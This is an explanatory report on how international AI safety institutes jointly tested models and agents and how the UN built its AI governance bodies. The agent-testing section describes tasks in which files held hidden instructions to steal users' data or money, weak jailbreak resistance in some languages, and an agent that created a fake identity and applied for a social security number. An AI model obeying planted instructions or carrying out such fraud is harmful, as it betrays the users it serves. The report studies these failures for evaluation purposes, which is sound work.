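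People found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. The report does not say which model got which score. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

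The AI judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair he had from a named person. The model advised him to consult a lawyer but also explained what the test required. The AI judge found this acceptable, but the human judge did not.

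These errors are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. An institute that relied on the AI judge alone could conclude that a model was safer in Japanese than it was.

Human judging had its own problems. The Canadian institute checked the Cantonese answers against the law and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. A correct answer in one country could therefore count as a failure in another, and better translation would not fix this. Vij and colleagues also reported results from a single run per language, after trial runs in a few languages had given consistent results.

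### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and take several steps to complete a task. The Network published the first results in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as the largest the members had run, although the United States did not take part.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a mock email program. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data or money. In the rest, the user was careless, for example by asking the agent to post several messages without noticing that one contained a password.

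The larger agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Even the best results were below those for the weakest category in the language exercise, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution. The pass rate therefore combined an agent's caution with its competence, which can have opposite effects. Canadian annotators noticed that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi and got stuck partway, whereas in English they would finish it. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A country that tested an agent in its own language today might get a reassuring result that would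 soon stop being true as models improved.

Some agents also noticed that the test was not real. One created a fake identity, used it to apply for a social security number, and then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. It is hard to know whether it would have done the same with a real form.

Two AI models judged the agents, and both were worse at it than the judge in the language exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, the AI judges classified the request as harmless. They made the most errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

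Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two models the same hacking puzzles under the same settings, then each varied some of the settings to see which ones affected the score. The puzzles came from two public collections. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The American centre provided the software for Cybench.

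Most of the settings made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million helped the agent solve almost no additional puzzles. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The report calls the affected model Model E in its analysis but Model F in its conclusions. The choice of puzzles mattered most, so comparing two institutes' "cyber scores" gives little indication of which model is more dangerous if the scores come from different collections of puzzles.

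Chance and technical faults also affected the scores. Each model attempted every InterCode puzzle ten times and solved about half of them on some attempts but not others, so a tester who allowed one attempt would get a different list of solved puzzles each time. Signs of technical trouble, such as a missing file or a broken connection, appeared in 13 percent of one model's InterCode failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The models could often have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what they could do.

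Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined the three institutes for the analysis. Together they found the errors by examining the transcripts, which record each step the agents took. The errors were not apparent from the final percentages alone.

### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other members divided the remaining work. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten tasks on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them, and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, ran models in any of the exercises, so money alone does not explain which members did. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

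The mission statement promises inclusion. Kenya added frauds common in its region to an international test, and its staff helped write the reports. But to repeat the test on a newer model, a Kenyan ministry would need computing power, access to the model and a scoring method that works in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise.

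That would be an inexpensive improvement, at least for open-weight models. It would also expose errors sooner, because the AI judges did worst in the languages the leading institutes know least.

### What the members agree on

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, to turn these lessons into common practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement:

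1. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. They should set up the model to suit the purpose, whether that is to find the best it can do or how it performs in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
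6. They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. They should state how uncertain the results are and design tests that resemble real use.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of these rules are standard scientific practice, though ten governments took a year to agree on them. The institutes had broken some of them in their joint exercises, usually for lack of time, and a written list makes it easier to object if that happens again.

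The members could not agree on five other questions: what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how standardised their reports should be, how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it, and whether they should always start from a risk model, an account of how the ability under test could lead to real-world harm.

The Network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers how to choose test collections, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and find faults.

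Three institutes published their own answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute covered testing whole systems and recommended realistic test environments and a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and human judges. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards, or that could enter training data and spoil the test. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. AISI already worked this way in 2024.

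The guidance is voluntary, and the members have no procedure for checking whether anyone follows it. Its best chance of having an effect is probably through the AI Office, or through companies and governments that write it into contracts, as some already do with ISO standards.

### How "safety" left the names

AISI was the first to change its name. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

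The US followed on 3 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had been voluntary.

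Observers disagreed about how much the rebranding had changed the US AI Safety Institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a "sharp ideological divergence" from the original body. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, welcomed the continuation of its core mission.

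FedScoop and MacKenzie were more accurate about the testing. After the change, the centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and its count of evaluations passed 40. But its duties also grew to include assessing "adversary" models and resisting foreign regulation. They do not include synthetic content, which was one of the Network's first priorities under American leadership.

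The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for the time being, so the centre's field of work did not change.

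CAISI's independence is a more serious concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre's director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money.

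The centre has continued to publish guidance, including a document, listed in NIST's news, on handling incidents during model training and testing. But guidance does not replace test results. If the centre finds a model dangerous and nobody outside the government hears of it, customers and other countries cannot act on the finding.

One remedy would be for Congress to give the centre a basis in law, as companies including OpenAI and Microsoft requested in 2024. The House science committee approved such a bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to reshape the centre by announcement, but would not by itself stop interference with the centre's findings.

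New York State started its own testing programme at Binghamton University in November 2026. Researchers there can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so they cannot replace the centre's access to unreleased models.

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members said that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust "a necessity", and the announcement linked trust to adoption, jobs and innovation.

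Critics have good reason to see this as a retreat. In 2024 the founding members said they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to minimise harm, but neither "risk" nor "harm" appears in the 2025 announcement. Two months later the members listed the use of risk models as an open question, although institutes meant to prevent disasters presumably need to understand how they could happen.

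The members can reply that the new name is more accurate because the Network was always mainly about measurement. Seah and colleagues, whose exercise came before the renaming, wrote that test results were "not the primary focus", and the exercises showed that the methods were too weak to support confident claims about safety. Individual institutes also still look for dangerous abilities under their new names, as the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview show.

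The members' explanation fits the joint work better, but the critics are right about what the ten governments are willing to say together. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since it did not take part in the agent exercise but hosted the San Diego meeting that approved the change. The Network can now agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, but it has no agreed position on what score would be too high.

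## The General Assembly takes up AI, 2023 to 2024

Most UN members had no seat in the Network, but they could vote in the General Assembly, which had so far left AI mainly to the UN's agencies. Secretary-General António Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. The Assembly adopted one resolution on civilian AI in March 2024 and another in July. That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance.

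### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft already had 55 sponsors, including all nine countries that later joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose tenth member is the EU. More than 120 states besides the United States backed the final text, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs announcement *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

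The Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. Reliability is the closest of these to what a safety institute measures.

The Assembly then encouraged governments to take seventeen kinds of measures, including channels for outsiders to report flaws and misuse, labels on AI-generated content, tests for bias, and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Another measure, testing systems for risks before release, is almost exactly what the institutes do. The Assembly wanted this testing to be "internationally interoperable", so that countries could compare or recognise each other's results without using identical methods. Britain and the United States already had institutes, but the Assembly did not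 mention them, and it referred to advanced AI systems only once.

In its strongest provision, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems "that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This is close to the ban Michelle Bachelet had requested in 2021. But the Assembly did not appoint anyone to decide which systems fail this test, so each government judges its own.

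China proposed resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China's representative argued that developing countries were not getting the full economic benefit of AI, as JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reported.

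The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. The Assembly encouraged governments to include AI in their national development plans. It also asked richer countries to share knowledge, train staff, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology, though only "on mutually agreed terms". The words "evaluation" and "testing" each appear only once, in a list of the stages of an AI system's life. The resolution's definition of trustworthy AI follows the American one but leaves out privacy and responsibility.

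The wording on business in the two resolutions reflects their sponsors' interests. Under the American resolution, companies, governments and others should together promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", while in the Chinese one the Assembly calls on the whole international community to provide it. China had an interest in this change because American export controls kept its companies from buying the most advanced chips.

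Still, the two texts overlap a good deal. Each begins with a promise to close the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and the American resolution also has a long paragraph on aid to developing countries. A government with few AI resources could support both without contradiction. Neither resolution came with money, but the Chinese one required the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

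### The Advisory Body

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but did not represent their employers. They published an interim report in December 2023, met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and released their final report on 19 September 2024.

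Before publishing its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held 18 detailed discussions of particular subjects. According to the report, more than 500 experts took part, and over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written comments. The report represents a majority view, and members did not have to endorse every point.

The Body also polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. When asked which harms might become much worse within 18 months, 78 percent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75 percent about the use of AI in war. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, a category that includes loss of control. The poll helps explain why the Body devoted more of its report to inequality and rights than to the dangers the institutes study.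 Answers varied by region, and the results mostly reflect the views of people the UN already knew, because the organisers drew most of the invitation list from their own contacts.

The Body concluded that AI governance had three gaps: too few countries took part, the various initiatives did not work together, and promises did not lead to action. The UN had these problems too. The Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, of which 23 were binding, including the convention on discrimination against women. It also listed 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

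### Counting the 118 countries

The Body's best-known finding is that 118 countries had no part in the main international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. To reach this number, it picked seven initiatives and checked which of the 193 UN members had endorsed each:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
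- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a research and policy forum (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- a ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024), separate from the statement of intent that led to the Network

A country had to sign in its own right, not just belong to the European Union or the African Union. Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, 68 had joined between one and six, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies had joined at least one.

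The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7. No other country could have matched them, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement. Including the G7 statement did not affect the figure of 118, since every G7 member had also joined other initiatives on the list.

A more serious objection is that the Body left out regional initiatives and everything done by the UN, including UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 states adopted. The 118 countries were therefore absent from only part of AI governance. But the count probably overstates the influence of the other 75. Twenty-one of them had joined only one initiative, and signing a declaration that others drafted gives a country little say in its contents.

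The Network launched two months after the report and included none of the 118, because all nine of its member countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### Safety institutes and the idea of an agency

The Body said little about the safety institutes. It wrote that a primary objective of the new institutes was "to ensure consistent and effective approaches to AI safety", and that harmonising these approaches would help AI systems meet high safety standards across borders. It also presented the institutes as a national response to gaps in the UN system. UNESCO deals with education ministries and ITU with telecommunications ministries, so neither covers AI as a whole. According to the Body, countries were filling such gaps with "new institutions", including "AI safety institutes or AI offices".

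This description fits the EU's AI Office better than the British institute, and the mismatch may explain why none of the Body's seven recommendations mentions the institutes. The Body wanted its proposed scientific panel to build on the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, but it proposed no way for the panel to obtain the institutes' test results.

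The Secretary-General had also asked the Body to consider a new international agency for AI. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth". The Body decided against recommending one for the time being, partly because governments would first need to accept treaty obligations that an agency could enforce, and they showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Body also thought nobody had yet made the case for powers to monitor and enforce.

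No existing agency offered a ready template for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they will not build weapons with it. It can do this because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, largely under government control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is spread across companies and countries, and an AI weapon may be cheap and easy to conceal. The agencies for aviation and shipping deal with mature technologies whose civilian and military uses are easy to separate, unlike those of a general-purpose AI model.

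The Body named developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that humans cannot control or contain, the release of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check whether states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

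The weakness in this plan is its timing. The Body warned that waiting for a threat to appear before responding might be too late, and states would probably need years to negotiate a treaty. In the meantime, it proposed that the scientific panel watch for warning signs and that governments share information about serious incidents. But determining whether a system can escape human control requires technical tests, and the Body did not propose that the panel run any.

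### What governments kept

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Body's final report. By then they had been negotiating for months, and their drafts already included a scientific panel similar to one the Body had suggested in its interim report. So the final report can have had little influence on most of the Compact, although the two overlap. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, which reprints the Compact's AI commitments, makes it possible to trace what happened to each of the seven recommendations:

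1. An international scientific panel. Governments adopted this. The Body wanted 30 to 50 members, an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks. The Compact promises a panel with balanced geographic representation but leaves its size and reporting schedule for later.
2. A policy dialogue. Governments adopted this in a looser form. The Body proposed two meetings a year, at which states could report serious AI incidents. The Compact provides for a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, without saying how often, and does not mention incidents.
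3. An AI standards exchange. The Compact only calls on standards organisations to work together. ITU and its partners later built the database that the Body had wanted, but the Body also wanted the exchange to evaluate standards and point out where new ones were needed.
4. A capacity development network, linking training centres that would share expertise, data and computing power. Governments weakened this to general support for partnerships and for existing UN programmes.
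5. A global fund for AI. The Body estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year would be enough to give every country a minimum of AI capacity, counting donations in kind. Governments asked the Secretary-General for a paper on voluntary ways to raise money.
6. A global framework for AI training data, with common rules on where the data come from and how developers may use them. Governments dropped this from the AI commitments and dealt with data governance more generally in another part of the Compact.
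7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments asked for a proposal for an office covering all digital technology. That office is UN ODET.

Governments most fully adopted the cheapest proposals, a panel of unpaid experts and a meeting held alongside other meetings, neither of which constrains anybody. The fund would have cost rich countries money, and the data framework could have restricted companies that collect training data wherever they can find it. The Secretary-General's July 2025 paper on financing lists options for how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Contributions would still be voluntary.

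### What governments gave up to agree on the Compact

The August 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) still had the panel producing annual assessments of AI risks, according to a paper by researchers at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. The adopted version sets no schedule and covers "impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Adding "opportunity" suited governments that worried more about missing out on AI than about being harmed by it. The AI section of the June draft also covered "emerging technologies", which negotiators later removed.

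States also clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The two Assembly resolutions had already excluded military AI, and none of the Compact's AI commitments mentions it. The foundation later wrote that successive revisions had made the Compact vaguer to secure broad agreement.

Critics also attacked the Compact's call for more investment in AI capacity, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Bot Populi, a website that publishes commentary on technology and development, argued that this repeats a mistake made with the internet. Companies had built the networks, but that had not been enough to bring people online. In 2023 only 5 percent of the world's people lived outside the reach of mobile broadband, but 38 percent lived within reach and did not use it. This is a fair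 warning for AI, because a country may have access to a chatbot through its phone networks and still lack anyone who can check whether it works in the local language.

The vagueness let governments agree to create the panel and the dialogue before they had settled what either would do. The Compact asked the Assembly's president to appoint one diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country to negotiate the details. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process". The Assembly set the terms of both bodies in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Governments will review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

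### One scientific report or two

The hardest question left open was who should write the scientific assessments of AI. Governments at Bletchley had already commissioned a report on AI risks outside the UN, now called the International AI Safety Report. It was chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its interim version appeared in May 2024. A UN panel could replace that report, copy it or do something different.

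*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The paper drew on a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

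They argue that the qualities people want from such a report conflict. A government is more likely to act on findings it helped to approve. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for this approach, representatives of 195 states approve the summary of each report line by line. This gives the reports political weight, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement. Research on advanced AI moves too fast for such a long process. Much of it appears without peer review, and companies keep some of the most important data to themselves, so a small group of scientists who can work quickly is better placed to follow it.

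The Bletchley report had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It went into technical depth, and an interim version took only months to produce. But it covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out older tools such as facial recognition. It also covered only risks, which led Ireland's representative to object that its tone was "excessively negative". Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government had given the chair full editorial control. The 118 governments would therefore have had little reason to treat the findings as their own.

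Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts for the expert report. The Network was the natural successor to the British effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had experience with similar work but a limited membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. They proposed shared advisers, joint events and observer seats to connect the two reports, but warned that closer ties could slow the scientists down and make the UN process less inclusive.

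The proposal was right about the trade-off, but producing two reports would also have drawbacks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that pooling scientific knowledge globally was the most efficient approach because it would avoid fragmenting and duplicating work. A small ministry might have to read two reports that disagreed, and the same few experts might have to write both. The split could also reproduce the inequality the Body had just measured. If the Network or the OECD hosted the expert report, a group of mostly rich countries would study the most powerful systems, while countries outside those groups would get a slow, negotiated document from the UN.

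The IPCC may also be the wrong model for the UN's half. Pouget and colleagues admitted that the model might be too ambitious, since similar bodies created later had not become as influential. Speed is a bigger problem. An IPCC-style report started in 2024 would appear between 2029 and 2031. Given how quickly models improved on AISI's hacking tasks, the summary could be out of date before governments finished approving it.

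The Assembly did not follow the IPCC model, and the Bletchley report continued outside the UN. There are now two reports, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but independent experts are responsible for both.

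## Creating the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 to early 2026

The Global Digital Compact left open who would choose the Panel's experts and whether governments could edit what the experts wrote. The UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, chaired the first talks on these questions on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in the consultations*, 2025). They then issued five drafts, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote.

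### Five drafts and a resolution

The "zero draft" of 19 March 2025 proposed a Panel with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint twenty experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect forty advisers to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by the civil society project CADE. The UN's five regional groups would share the advisory seats equally, but a general requirement of geographical balance later replaced this quota. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) wanted industry representatives on the Panel and protection against political interference.

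The May draft merged the committees into a single panel of forty and gave governments a much larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a "Plenary on AI", a new Assembly body that would meet twice a year and give the Panel input. The Plenary would also elect half of a separate committee that would appoint the experts.

Three weeks later both the Plenary and the appointment committee were gone. In the 4 June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would propose forty names and the Assembly would appoint them. That arrangement lasted. Negotiators kept changing the limits on who could serve and what the Dialogue should lead to:

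| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the experts | What the Dialogue leads to, besides summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing further |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half picked by the Secretary-General | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
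| 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | A resolution before the review |
| 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | A negotiated declaration |
| 26 August (adopted) | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

A declaration would not have been binding, but diplomats cite agreed texts in later negotiations, so they fight over the wording. "Common understandings" commits them to less than a declaration would.

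Government nominations had a similar history. Both June drafts required the Secretary-General to give them "due consideration". The July draft on the United Nations website omitted that phrase, but the adopted text restored it. Developing countries had wanted governments more involved in choosing experts, so restoring it may have helped to secure their agreement. At the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

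### What the Panel can do

Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so a member who works for a ministry or a company does not represent it on the Panel.

Each year the Panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It could report, for example, that certain models can break into company networks, how strong the evidence is, and what happened in countries that require testing before release, but it could not recommend that other countries require testing. This restriction makes it harder for governments to dismiss the report as political. It also makes the report less useful to small ministries that have no staff to turn findings into policy, and these ministries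 are among the readers the UN most wants to reach.

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs on subjects that cannot wait for the next report.

The Panel's members synthesise existing research and do not test models. The resolution gives them no right to see a company's data or an institute's unpublished results, so they lose evidence when an institute stops publishing test reports, as the American centre has done. They may consult outside experts informally, including institute staff. They can set up working groups as they see fit, and one of their two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

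Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and keep doing so once appointed. Negotiators weakened this rule in the 4 June draft, which only "encouraged" disclosure, but later made it compulsory again. The Assembly did not say who examines the disclosures or what happens after that. It excluded only UN employees outright, so an AI company's employee can disclose the job and then help write about the company's products, unless the Panel's own rules prevent it.

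The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General supports it "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions. An AI developer could therefore help pay for an assessment of its own industry, but all contributions must be public.

### The Dialogue's mandate

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN meeting. Sharing the occasion saves money and spares small delegations an extra trip, but two days leaves little time for discussion. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours.

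The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety is only one of the seven, partly because many governments distrusted the word. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, worked on the Compact negotiations. She told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to a powerful technology. She said a consensus on the need to discuss safety and risk management had only recently begun to form.

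Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and scheduled its first full session for Geneva in July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The second session's co-chairs are responsible for reaching the "common understandings", which will feed into the Compact's review.

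In February 2026, diplomats and experts preparing for Geneva identified a lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Some called for more standardised safety evaluations. The Network had already spent more than a year working on evaluation methods, but most governments in the Dialogue had not taken part.

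### Why the mandate leaves out military AI

Governments kept to the Compact's non-military scope. The 24 June draft excluded military AI from the resolution, and by July the exclusion also covered everything the Panel and the Dialogue might do.

States already had disarmament forums for military AI, and they disagree about it more openly than about civilian AI. Including it would probably have prevented consensus on the resolution. Later in 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, warning in its *Explanation of vote* of "centralized control" over a critical technology and the country's "warfighters".

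The military discussions started earlier, in 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised the problem of weapons that select targets by themselves. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). One encouraged progress towards negotiations on autonomous weapons (164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions). Another arranged further talks on military AI in general (167 to 5, with 5 abstentions). The third demanded human control over nuclear command systems (118 to 9, with 44 abstentions). The United States and Russia voted against all three. Goldberg's introduction to the Dwan interview,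 published in late November 2026, mentions a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, which is awkward for general-purpose models. The Panel can assess the risk that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital's network, but not the risk that an army will use the same model to do so.

### Choosing the forty

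The UN accepted applications for the Scientific Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. Staff of the ITU, UNESCO and UN ODET reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 candidates.

The list included 19 women and 21 men. RFI's *AI Is Fuelling the 'Digital Colonisation' of Africa, Warns UN Scientist* puts the number of countries represented at 37, and nearly half of the members come from developing regions, according to the UN Foundation's summary. The United States and China each have two members, the maximum allowed. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics professor. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing.

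Without the cap on nationality, a list based on research output alone would probably have been mostly American and Chinese researchers. The cap does not limit the influence of American companies in the same way, since their staff may hold other nationalities. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, although both American members are academics.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

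The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour (AP, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

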